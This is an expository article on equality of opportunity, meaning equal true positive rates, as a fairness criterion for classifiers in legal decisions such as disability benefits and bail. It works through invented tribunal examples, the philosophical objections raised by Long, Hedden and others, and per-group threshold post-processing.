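# Equality of opportunity as a fairness criterion for classifiers in legal decisions: equal true positive rates and their limits

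## What the criterion says

Equality of opportunity is a statistical fairness criterion for classifiers, the rules or programs that sort people into classes. It applies where a decision gives people something they want, and it requires that the same share of those who merit the favourable decision receive it in every protected group. The computer scientists Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, with loans, college places and promotions in mind. The criterion is much narrower than the moral ideal of the same name in political philosophy, since it requires only that these percentages be equal.

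Courts, tribunals and agencies make many decisions of this form, such as whether to release a defendant, grant asylum, award benefits or uphold a claim. The criterion can be used to check software that advises on these decisions, or to audit the officials who make them. A gap in true positive rates between groups can come from discrimination, but it can also come from officials weighing features of a case that the law requires them to weigh. Much of the difficulty in using the criterion in law is separating these two explanations.

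### The confusion matrix

Suppose a tribunal decides claims for a disability benefit. Each applicant has a file with medical reports, a work history and an age. The tribunal uses the file to reach a decision, Ŷ, which is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. In machine learning terms, the tribunal is a classifier because it uses known features to guess something unknown. It doesn't matter here whether judges or computer programs make the decisions.

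The unknown is the target label Y, which is 1 if the applicant is actually entitled to the benefit and 0 if not. The label stands in for merit. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the label as one way to divide a population into strata whose members have an equal claim to acceptance. The protected group G is a category, such as race or sex, on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination.

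Decision and label together give four possible results, which statisticians set out in a confusion matrix.

| | Entitled (Y = 1) | Not entitled (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (Ŷ = 1) | True positive | False positive |
| Refusal (Ŷ = 0) | False negative | True negative |

An auditor draws up one matrix for each group and compares rates across groups. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of entitled people who receive a grant, calculated as true positives divided by everyone in the "entitled" column. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by everyone in the "not entitled" column. Precision is the share of grants that go to entitled people, calculated along a row as true positives divided by all grants. The base rate is the share of the whole group that is entitled.

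### The definitions

Hardt, Price and Srebro begin with a stricter criterion, equalized odds. A classifier satisfies it if Ŷ and G are independent conditional on Y. This means that once an observer knows whether an applicant is entitled, learning the applicant's group does not help predict whether the classifier will grant the application. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups a and b, the criterion can be written as two equations.

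P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

The first equation makes the true positive rates equal, and the second does the same for the false positive rates. Equality of opportunity requires only the first. In the lending example of Hardt and colleagues, people who will repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the criterion does not restrict how people who will default are treated.

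Dropping the second equation leaves false positives unconstrained. In their survey *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) give an extreme example in which an employer hires one of two qualified women, one of two qualified men, and 94 unqualified men. The true positive rate is 50% for both sexes, so equality of opportunity holds. The second equation on its own is called predictive equality.

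Three other criteria compare different quantities. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, without regard to the target label. Hardt and colleagues object that a decision-maker could satisfy it by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out a perfect classifier wherever base rates differ. Equality of opportunity and equalized odds always allow a perfect classifier, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

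Predictive parity requires equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) write that equal error rates matter to the person being judged, while equal precision matters to the official who has to rely on the result.

Calibration concerns scores. Many tools give each person a number S, and a decision follows when the number passes some threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if, at every value s, the label is equally common in all groups:

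P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

Barocas and colleagues use a stricter version of calibration in which this common frequency must also equal the score s, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the favourable label. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold. Suppose scores of 0.9 and 0.6 both lead to a grant and are accurate in each group. If 80 of 100 successful applicants in one group scored 0.9 and the other 20 scored 0.6, about 84 of them are entitled. If 20 of 100 in the other group scored 0.9 and 80 scored 0.6, about 66 are entitled.

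Every criterion in this list is oblivious in Hardt and colleagues' sense, meaning that it depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the group and the decision or score. It does not use the contents of the file or the reasons for the decision. Hardt and colleagues chose this restriction partly because outsiders often cannot inspect a score's workings, and partly because going further would require subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular features.

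### A worked example

Suppose the tribunal decides 200 claims from each of two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Grants to entitled applicants | 80 | 30 |
| Refusals of entitled applicants | 20 | 20 |
| Grants to other applicants | 10 | 15 |
| Refusals of other applicants | 90 | 135 |
| True positive rate | 80/100 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 10/100 = 10% | 15/150 = 10% |
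| Precision | 80/90 = 89% | 30/45 = 67% |
| Grant rate | 90/200 = 45% | 45/200 = 22.5% |

The true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the tribunal fails equality of opportunity. It therefore fails equalized odds, even though its false positive rates match. It also fails predictive parity and demographic parity.

The tribunal wrongly refuses 20 people in each group. They make up a fifth of the entitled applicants in A and two fifths of those in B, so recall is 80% in A and 60% in B. As a share of refusals, however, the same mistakes make A appear disadvantaged, because 20 of the 110 refusals in A are wrong (18%), compared with 20 of the 155 in B (13%).

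Ten more grants to entitled members of B would bring recall there to 40 out of 50, or 80%, and close the gap. The false positive rates would stay at 10%, so equalized odds would hold too. The grant rate in B would rise only to 27.5%, and precision to 40 out of 55, or 73%, because the base rates are still 50% and 25%. An identity that Chouldechova derives from the confusion matrix makes the dependence explicit. With p for the base rate,

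false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, its precision is 89% in group A, where the ratio of positives to negatives, p/(1 − p), is 1, and 73% in group B, where that ratio is one third.

Demographic parity would require the tribunal to make 90 grants in B to match the 90 in A. Only 50 people in B are entitled, so at least 40 grants would go to people with no right to the benefit. A tribunal that made no errors would violate demographic parity, because it would grant 50% of the claims in A and 25% of those in B.

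The ten extra grants are hard to make in practice because the tribunal does not know which of its 155 refusals in B concern entitled people, and loosening the standard generally would also benefit people who are not entitled. The usual technical remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. The tribunal could also equalise recall by refusing 20 more entitled members of A, since the criterion does not specify what the shared rate must be.

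### Coding the favourable outcome

Equality of opportunity covers people whose label is 1, so whoever applies it must assign 1 to the outcome that the person concerned wants. This coding is natural when the decision grants a benefit, but in tools that predict misconduct, 1 usually stands for the misconduct. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) call a failure such as a new arrest "positive" because it motivates the assessment, and Chouldechova likewise writes Y = 1 for a person who reoffends.

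Under that coding, the true positive rate is the share of future offenders whom the tool rates as high risk, so equalizing it across groups would give equal detection. The people with a claim to release are those who will not offend, whom the tool codes as 0, and the decision they want is a low-risk rating, also coded as 0. Equality of opportunity for release therefore means equal true negative rates in the tool's coding. Berk and colleagues note that, for recidivism, the criterion concerns those who did not recidivate. Since the true negative and false positive rates add up to 100%, equal true negative rates also mean equal false positive rates.

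Invented parole figures from Berk and colleagues show how an audit can go wrong depending on which outcome is coded as positive. Of 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole, 500 in each group succeed, and the tool predicts success for 300 of them in each group. Equality of opportunity for release therefore holds, at 60%. In a version tuned to make its predictions of success equally reliable for both sexes, the tool predicts failure for 300 of the 500 women who fail and 800 of the 1,000 men who fail. Because the tool codes failure as the positive outcome, an auditor who copied its "true positive rates" would find 60% and 80% and report a violation.

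The same translation applies to COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The dispute that followed was about false positive rates. If not reoffending is coded as the positive outcome, the same finding is a gap in true positive rates. The software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018) uses this coding and lists "Did not recidivate" as the favourable label for the COMPAS data.

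Makhlouf and colleagues recommend equal opportunity when the positive outcome is desirable, as in hiring, and predictive equality when it is undesirable, as in dismissal. For a yes-or-no decision, swapping the positive and negative labels turns one criterion into the other, so both recommendations apply the same rule.

A bad event can be coded as the positive outcome when a high-risk rating brings help. *Case Study* (2020) describes a model that predicts repeat misdemeanours so that social services can offer support before they happen. The favourable decision is a place in the programme, which cannot serve everyone in need, and the people with a claim to a place are those at risk of a further offence. Equality of opportunity here means equal recall for repeat offences across groups.

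### What can serve as the target label

In the worked example, the label recorded who was actually entitled. In real legal data, someone has to supply the label, and it can record a later event, a past official decision, or the legally correct answer.

For bail and parole, the outcome treated as true is usually a later event. *Transparency Tools for Fairness in AI (Luskin)* (2020) recommends training a parole model on whether people were rearrested after release, rather than on the parole board's own decisions, as "arguably a more objective" truth. Rearrest is at least separate from the decision being examined, but it is known only for people whom the board released. Nobody observes what a detained person would have done, which is called the selective labels problem.

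Rearrest also differs from reoffending. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 released people, 40 reoffend, and a tool rates as safe 45 of the 60 who do not reoffend and none of the 40 who do. Recall is 75% in both groups. If the police arrest 30 of the 40 reoffenders in the first group, 20 of the 40 in the second, and nobody else, then 70 people in the first group and 80 in the second have no rearrest. Recall measured on that label is 64% (45/70) in the first group and 56% (45/80) in the second. Arrest practice alone produces this eight-point gap, which appears to disadvantage the group with fewer arrests.

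A model can also look fair for rearrest but be unfair for reoffending, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows. How much this matters depends on how closely arrests track offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes varies with the offender's race, whereas an earlier study by Beck and Blumstein had treated such arrests as a nearly unbiased measure with respect to race. Parole and probation conditions also matter because they affect rearrest more directly than they affect recidivism, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026).

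Past official decisions are easier to collect, because courts publish judgments and agencies keep files. Makhlouf and colleagues distinguish such labels, which record somebody's judgment, from an observed truth. In their example, a college can label applicants by whether it admitted them or by whether they later graduated with high marks. Recall on labels taken from past decisions measures agreement with past officials, so it can hide the disparity that an audit is meant to find. If a program learned from the tribunal's decisions and reproduced them exactly, its recall against those decisions would be 100% in both groups. The 20 entitled members of B whom the tribunal refused would be labelled 0 and drop out of the calculation. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide for software developers, warns that labels may have little value if the historical data contain bias.

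If "merit" means entitlement under the law, the criterion needs the legally correct answer, which is seldom available. Philosophers of law dispute whether such an answer always exists. Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases have a right answer in principle, while the legal realists and their successors held that rules often leave the result open. Even if Dworkin was right, the answer is seldom known in practice. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) points out that we don't know what a court would have held in a case that settled, or what a higher court would have held in a case that was not appealed.

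Researchers tested how the choice of label affects a model's predictions in fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights, where seven-judge Chambers decide most cases and a Grand Chamber of 17 has the final say. Because they treated the Grand Chamber's view as the truth, they had 191 firm labels and 5,902 uncertain ones. They trained models under nine ways of handling the uncertain cases, such as accepting the Chamber's result, keeping only unanimous judgments, or counting a violation if any judge had voted for one. For one ordinary case, the average prediction of a violation ranged from 0.02 to 0.93 depending on the method. The models predicted Grand Chamber outcomes poorly, so the experiment cannot identify the best method, but it shows how strongly a model's output can depend on the choice of label.

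Researchers sometimes estimate the correct answer from other evidence. Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust did this for US disability benefits in *How Large are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?*, using indicators they assumed to be unbiased measures of applicants' true disability status. They concluded that about 20% of the people who ultimately received benefits were not disabled, and that 60% of those turned down were. Calculating recall from these figures also requires the award rate. Recall would be 57% if half of all applicants succeeded, and 76% if 70% did. Award rates varied widely between states, from 31% in Texas to 65% in New Hampshire in 2000, according to NBER's *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process*, a summary of the research. Without knowing which applicants were disabled, nobody can say how much of that variation came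 from errors and how much from differences between the applicants.

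## Moral arguments for and against equal true positive rates

### Why the criterion suits decisions that grant something

A tribunal wrongs a person when it refuses them a benefit they are legally entitled to. In the worked example, it wrongs 20 applicants in each group this way, and each has a complaint that doesn't depend on how anyone else fared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes such non-comparative complaints from comparative ones, in which a person objects to faring worse than others. Equality of opportunity concerns a comparative complaint, which here is that the tribunal wrongly refuses 40% of the entitled applicants in group B but only 20% of those in group A.

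The argument for equal true positive rates is that everyone who holds a legal entitlement has an equal claim to it. Any real procedure will wrongly deny some entitled people, but race or sex is no reason for one of them to bear more of that risk than another. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a more general principle. They call a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm because of morally arbitrary social traits. If entitlement is the feature that justifies paying one applicant and not another, this principle requires equal true positive rates. By the same reasoning, innocent defendants who face the same charge should run the same risk of a mistaken conviction.

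A perfect classifier always has equal true positive rates across groups, and Hardt and colleagues add that equal rates become easier to achieve as accuracy improves. A decision-maker who wants to comply therefore has a reason to make fewer mistakes.

### The burden of uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues build on this point by arguing that the criterion gives decision-makers an incentive to collect better evidence, because it moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to them. Without this incentive, decision-makers may prefer to err towards refusal. Makhlouf and colleagues observe that fairness in lending depends more on reaching deserving applicants than on making sure every borrower deserves a loan. Lenders have the opposite priority, because the interest on a good loan is small compared with the loss on a bad one.

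Suppose that entitled members of B see doctors less often, so their files contain fewer medical reports. If the tribunal applies one standard of proof to everyone, it will refuse more of them, and they will lose benefits because of gaps in the evidence. A duty to reach 80% recall in B shifts the burden of those gaps to the tribunal, which must find ten more entitled people among its 155 refusals in B. If it relaxes the standard and grants two unentitled claims for every entitled one, it makes 20 additional wrongful grants, which cost $200,000 at $10,000 each. Reliable medical examinations for all 155 people, at $1,000 each, would cost $155,000. Leaving aside the benefits that it owes anyway, the tribunal would save money by ordering the examinations.

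This argument works only if the decision-maker bears the consequences of wrongful grants and can obtain better evidence. An agency that pays benefits from its own budget has a reason to investigate, but when a court releases a dangerous defendant, the victim suffers the main harm. An asylum tribunal may be unable to get records from a country at war. The decision-maker can also meet the criterion more easily by refusing more people in A who are entitled to a grant than by gathering better evidence.

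### Where the fit is poor

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, list the moral assumptions behind equal true positive rates, using bank loans as their example. A regulator who requires equal true positive rates for men and women makes three assumptions, all open to dispute: that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that only people who would repay have a claim to one, and that equality is the right goal even if it leaves both sexes worse off.

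Equality of opportunity assumes that only one side's claims count, which is harder to defend in legal disputes between two parties. In an eviction case, a ruling for the tenant is a ruling against the landlord. Suppose tenants with a good defence win equally often whatever their race, but the court also lets many tenants of one race stay when they have no defence. Equality of opportunity is satisfied, but those tenants' landlords lose cases they should win. Makhlouf and colleagues advise against the criterion wherever unequal numbers of false positives matter for fairness. Equalized odds is a better choice for such cases, and for release decisions that put victims at risk, because it also requires equal false positive rates.

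A favourable decision made in error can also hurt the person who receives it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, point out that a loan harms a borrower who will default. Counting every favourable decision as a benefit would then be a mistake.

The criterion needs more care when applied to decisions that impose a burden. Makhlouf and colleagues exclude dismissals from its scope because the serious error there is dismissing someone who performs well. But if keeping the job counts as the favourable outcome, the criterion covers that error by requiring that good employees keep their jobs at the same rate in every group. When the burden is severe, though, equality between groups may matter less than the error rate itself. A state that imprisoned 20% of innocent defendants in every group would satisfy the criterion and still commit a grave injustice.

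### Formal and substantive equality of opportunity

Drawing on the philosopher Richard Arneson, Weerts and colleagues describe equality of opportunity in political philosophy as the ideal that social positions should be open to everyone with the relevant attributes, and that selectors should judge applicants on those attributes alone. Formal interpretations require only this, while substantive interpretations also require that everyone have a real chance to acquire the attributes. John Rawls held that people with similar talent and ambition should have similar prospects whatever their social background. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that come from informed choice and reject those that come from luck.

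The statistical criterion is closest to the formal ideal, since both take people's present merits as given. But a tribunal that judges every file by the same kinds of relevant evidence meets the formal ideal and may still have a lower true positive rate for group B, if that group's files contain less evidence. If the tribunal closes the gap by lowering the threshold for B, it decides partly by group, and Weerts and colleagues note that group-specific thresholds seem to violate formal equality of opportunity.

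In earlier work with other co-authors, Heidari connected the statistical criteria to egalitarian theory through "undeserved utility", which Baumann and colleagues explain as the difference between the utility a person receives and the utility based on that person's effort. In the tribunal example, let a grant be worth 1 and a refusal 0, and let entitlement stand in for effort. An entitled applicant then has an undeserved utility of 0 after a grant and −1 after a refusal. The average for entitled applicants is −0.2 in A and −0.4 in B, and the two averages are equal exactly when recall is equal. This result depends on treating entitlement as a measure of effort, which is a strange way to think about disability.

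Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, link equal true positive rates to Rawls. They also report Arneson's objection that equality of opportunity cannot deal with stunted ambition or with selection by bigotry. In legal decisions, someone who has learned to expect nothing from officials may never file a claim, and a true positive rate calculated among applicants leaves that person out. If bigotry has shaped the standard of merit, equal true positive rates show only that officials apply a prejudiced standard evenly.

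Past injustice can also affect who meets a standard that is reasonable in itself. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine 20 male applicants, 16 of them qualified, and 20 female applicants, two of them qualified. An employer who hires eight qualified men and one qualified woman has a true positive rate of 50% for both sexes. If the jobs pay well, the men can give their children a better education, and the gap may widen in the next generation. Makhlouf and colleagues consider it controversial whether this is a fault in the criterion or a separate question about remedies. A similar problem arises if a disability benefit requires several years of paid work. A woman who left work to care for relatives isn't entitled to it, so refusing her doesn't lower the true positive rate for women.

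According to Weerts and colleagues, the right measure of fairness depends on how an inequality arose. They find the case for equal error rates strongest when the labels are sound and the base rates are equal, but the model is less accurate for one group. If officials have measured merit wrongly, error rates calculated from those measurements cannot establish fairness. If unequal life chances have reduced one group's qualifications, a more lenient threshold may be justified, but how lenient it should be depends on how much damage the injustice did, and equalizing error rates does not measure that. A tribunal usually cannot waive a work requirement, so the legislature would have to provide the remedy.

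### Whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that unequal error rates are not a form of unfairness. Long discusses false positive rates in tools that code rearrest as the positive outcome. If release is coded as the positive outcome instead, the same rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, so his argument applies directly to equality of opportunity.

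His main example is a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and in each section one in five of those Bs goes to a paper that deserved an A. That is two papers in Section 1 and four in Section 2, so she recognises 18 of the 20 A papers in Section 1 but only six of the 10 in Section 2. Her true positive rate is therefore 90% in Section 1 and 60% in Section 2.

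Filbert, a student in Section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that he would have had a better chance in Section 1. Long replies that the teacher uses the same rubric in both sections, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other one. He can still complain that his own grade is wrong, but not about how the procedure treats his section. Long concludes that if no member of a group has a complaint about how the procedure treats the group, the unequal rate is not enough to make the procedure unfair to it.

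The tribunal's figures could have come from an equally uniform rule. Suppose that, on the evidence, 90 applicants in A each have a probability of 8/9 of being entitled, and the other 110 each have a probability of 2/11. In B, 45 applicants each have a probability of 2/3, and the other 155 each have a probability of 4/31. If these probabilities are accurate and the tribunal grants every claim that is more likely than not to be valid, recall is 80% in A and 60% in B, as in the worked example. Anyone refused in B would also have been refused in A with the same file. But the tribunal could also have reached these totals by refusing ten people in B whose files were as strong as those it accepted in A. Those ten would have good reason to wish they belonged to A, and Long's reasoning would support their complaint.

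Whether an applicant has reason to prefer the other group's position depends partly on what the comparison holds fixed. Long holds the evidence fixed. A defender of equal recall can instead hold the disability fixed and ask what file an equally disabled member of A would probably have had. If people in A get better medical care, an entitled member of B has a reason to prefer A's position. Long could answer that this is a complaint against the health system, since the tribunal did the best it could with the file. But where the tribunal could have ordered an examination, the burden-of-uncertainty argument supports a complaint against the tribunal.

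Long also argues that equalizing error rates leads to implausible recommendations. The teacher would have to raise grades in Section 2, or lower them in Section 1, merely because the sections contain different numbers of good papers. In another case, officials use a risk score to give cash to people who are likely to be rearrested. Black defendants have the higher base rate in his data, so equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for them. Officials would then refuse some Black defendants while paying white defendants with the same risk. Equal recall can have the same effect in disability benefits. If a disadvantaged group does more dangerous work and therefore has a higher base rate of disability, an accurate score with a common threshold will usually give that group the higher recall. Equalizing recall would then require a stricter standard for that group or a looser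 one for everyone else.

Equal rates seem fair, on Long's account, because people confuse decisions under uncertainty with lotteries. If the tribunal knew which 150 applicants were entitled but could afford only 110 grants, a fair lottery would give each of them a 73% chance. A tribunal that doesn't know who is entitled cannot hold such a lottery. It has to choose a threshold, and Long thinks fairness depends on whether the threshold gives proper weight to the harm of each kind of mistake. In the simplest model, the tribunal should grant a claim when the probability p that it is valid satisfies

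p > harm of a wrongful grant / (harm of a wrongful grant + harm of a wrongful refusal)

If a wrongful refusal is four times as harmful as a wrongful grant, the threshold is 20%. Long objects to adjusting thresholds just because base rates differ, but he accepts different thresholds for different groups when mistakes harm one group more. He suggests that pretrial detention may be worse for Black defendants and their communities. Error rates can also matter indirectly, because the damage from needless detention may compound where it is common.

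Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) gives a counterexample with equal base rates. Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true probability of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, ten people in each room get heads. A rule that predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5 identifies nine of the ten heads in Room A and six of the ten in Room B.

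The rule uses only the relevant information and ignores the rooms, so Hedden calls it perfectly fair. But it violates equality of opportunity and every other criterion he considers except calibration. He concludes that none of the violated criteria is necessary for fairness, though he accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness.

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal recall, but it helps less with interpreting a gap between real social groups. If each room held thousands of people, random assignment would be very unlikely to produce such different mixes of coins, so a large and lasting gap between social groups of that size needs an explanation. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with three colleagues. They mainly argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness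 constraints.

One can also defend equalized odds against the example by defining "qualified" in terms of a fact that already holds when the decision is made. A person then counts as a heads person if their coin favours heads, however it later lands. On this definition, the rule classifies everyone correctly, and the true positive rate is 100% in both rooms. The revised criterion requires the objective chance of a correct decision to be the same across groups for qualified people, and the same across groups for unqualified people.

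This version suits legal entitlements well. A disability claimant is already entitled or not when the tribunal decides, so 60% recall in B means the tribunal is mistaken about an existing fact for 40% of the entitled claimants there. For release decisions, the relevant fact would be how dangerous the defendant is now, and a later arrest is only a rough sign of that. The revised criterion also counts misleading evidence as a source of unfairness. Poverty and unemployment can raise a defendant's predicted risk even if that person poses little danger, and such evidence is more common for members of marginalised groups. However, officials cannot directly check whether they meet the criterion, because they don't know who is truly qualified. Long judges the procedure by the evidence available to officials, so he and a defender of this version could agree on every fact about the tribunal and still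 disagree about whether it is fair.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman focuses on the balance between the two kinds of error. As Hedden describes her proposal, an auditor divides each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate and compares the results. Different ratios may mean that the decision-maker gives more weight to avoiding one kind of error in one group than in the other. Hellman treats a difference as potential evidence of unfairness but does not require the ratios to be equal.

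In the tribunal example, the ratio is 10/20, or 0.5, in A and 10/40, or 0.25, in B, which suggests that the tribunal leans further towards refusal in B. If the tribunal wrongly granted 30 claims in B instead of 15, the false positive rate in B would be 20% and the ratio would match A's, but recall would still be only 60%. Hellman's measure can therefore fail to detect that a tribunal is less accurate for one group. It can also suggest unfairness where there is none, since the ratio in Hedden's example is 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B under a single fair rule.

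### Levelling down

The tribunal could equalize recall at 60% by refusing 20 more entitled members of A. They would lose a benefit the law gives them, and nobody in B would gain. Philosophers raise this levelling-down objection against any theory that values equality for its own sake. Weerts and colleagues show that it applies in practice to machine learning. Changing thresholds adds no information about the group for which a model is less accurate, so equalizing both error rates can mean making predictions worse for the other group. Formal criteria can also defeat wider goals. In a college admissions example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), several popular definitions of fairness lead to a student body that is both less diverse and less well prepared than one chosen by policies aimed directly at those outcomes.

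The objection is weaker when places are scarce. Weerts and colleagues give the example of job interviews, where rejecting one candidate makes room for another. If the tribunal were allocating a fixed number of places in supported housing, it could move seven places from entitled members of A to entitled members of B, which would make recall 73% in A and 74% in B. Past injustice against B might justify this redistribution. An ordinary statutory benefit has no fixed number of places, so refusing a valid claim in A helps no one in B.

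Another reply keeps the concern for groups but gives up strict equality. Baumann and colleagues describe several alternatives from theories of distributive justice. Under maximin, the right option is the one that is best for the worst-off group. Prioritarianism maximises total benefit, with extra weight on benefits to the worst-off group, and sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum level. The table applies the first two to the tribunal, treating recall as each group's benefit and, for prioritarianism, giving the worse-off group double weight.

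| Option | Recall in A | Recall in B | Lower of the two | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 60% | 60 | 200 |
| Refuse 20 more entitled people in A | 60% | 60% | 60 | 180 |
| Move seven places from A to B | 73% | 74% | 73 | 220 |
| Find ten more entitled people in B | 80% | 80% | 80 | 240 |

Finding more entitled people in B is the best option under both prioritarianism and maximin. If the tribunal can't do that and has no places to move, leaving things as they are is better than levelling down under prioritarianism. Under maximin the two are equally good, because recall in B is 60% either way. A sufficientarian minimum of 70% would rule out the present situation but would not justify levelling down.

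Baumann and colleagues also suggest combining equality with a floor, so that no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. With a floor of 80% for A, the tribunal could comply only by raising recall in B. Such a floor has a separate justification when the decision concerns a legal entitlement, because each of the 20 extra people refused in A would have a valid claim, and bringing the two groups' rates closer together would not justify refusing it.

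## Mathematical results: how the criterion is met and what it costs

### Scores, thresholds and ROC curves

Suppose the disability tribunal has software that reads each file and gives the claim a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it is valid. The tribunal grants every claim that scores above a threshold. If it lowers the threshold, it grants more valid claims but also more invalid ones, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate both rise.

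A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. Each threshold gives one point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the tribunal refuses everyone, to the top right, where it grants every claim. A useless score gives a diagonal line between those corners, and the curve for a perfect score passes through the top left corner. An auditor can draw a separate curve for each group. Hardt and colleagues stress that a lower curve for one group means the score predicts less accurately for that group, not that fewer of its members merit the favourable decision.

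The table gives four points on each group's curve, using invented figures that extend the worked example. Group A has 100 entitled applicants out of 200, group B has 50 out of 200, and the score is calibrated. The last column gives the total number of wrongful refusals and wrongful grants across both groups when the tribunal sets the same recall for each.

| Recall | Wrongful grants in A | Wrongful grants in B | Total errors at this shared recall |
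|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 (3%) | 15 (10%) | 78 |
| 70% | 6 (6%) | 23 (15%) | 74 |
| 80% | 10 (10%) | 35 (23%) | 75 |
| 90% | 25 (25%) | 60 (40%) | 100 |

The percentages in brackets are false positive rates. With a single threshold of 0.5, the tribunal reaches 80% recall in A and 60% in B, as in the original example, and makes 65 errors. B's curve lies below A's, so the same recall comes with a higher false positive rate in B.

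### Choosing a threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues equalize recall by post-processing, which means adjusting the decisions of a trained model without retraining it. The tribunal picks a target recall, say 80%, and finds the threshold that produces it in each group. It then calculates the expected loss, which is the average penalty for the resulting errors, and tries other targets until it finds the one with the lowest expected loss. The search is quick because the loss in each group is a convex function of recall, so any local minimum of the total loss is also the overall minimum. A computer can compare two targets, discard the part of the range that cannot contain the minimum, and continue with the rest.

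If both kinds of error count equally, the best target in the table is 70%, with 74 errors. Compared with the single threshold, the tribunal refuses 14 more people in A, each with a 71% chance of being entitled, and accepts 13 more in B, each with a 38% chance. Recall in A falls from 80% to 70% because the method minimises the total loss and does not prevent levelling down. If a wrongful refusal counts twice as much as a wrongful grant, the best target rises to 80%. Without the constraint, the tribunal would then choose 90% for A and 70% for B.

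The tribunal needs to know which applicants were really entitled only when it sets the thresholds. After that, it uses just the score and the applicant's group, though discrimination law often restricts explicit use of group membership.

Equality of opportunity requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate, so their points on the ROC graph must be at the same height. If the ROC curves are continuous, both cover every rate from 0 to 100%, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the points must coincide, but the two curves may meet only at the corners. In that case, the tribunal has to worsen its decisions in the group with the higher curve, which it can do with a lottery.

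For example, a threshold of 0.5 gives B a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. To match both rates in A, the tribunal could grant, at random, 26 of every 35 claims that score above 0.5 and one of every 35 that score below it, thereby accepting 60 entitled people and 10 others in A. This rule results in 85 errors across the two groups. The best rule that satisfies equalized odds results in about 83, compared with 74 under equality of opportunity.

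Equality of opportunity can also require a lottery if many people share the same score. In the example, meeting a target of 75% would mean choosing among applicants with the same score in each group. This problem can arise with tools that have only a few score levels, such as COMPAS, which has ten.

Post-processing works well when the original score is good. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best classifier satisfying equality of opportunity can always be built from a person's group and the true probability of a favourable label given everything known about that person. They also prove that a score close to this ideal gives a result close to the best. Two scores are close if, at every threshold, they place nearly the same share of each group's entitled people, and of its unentitled people, above it. If these shares never differ by more than one percentage point, and each error adds at most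 1 to the loss, the extra loss is at most about 0.03 per person. The guarantee compares the result only with other classifiers that meet the criterion, and even the best of these may be poor. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend collecting better features and more data first, and post-processing only when that is no longer possible.

### Constraints during training and limited data

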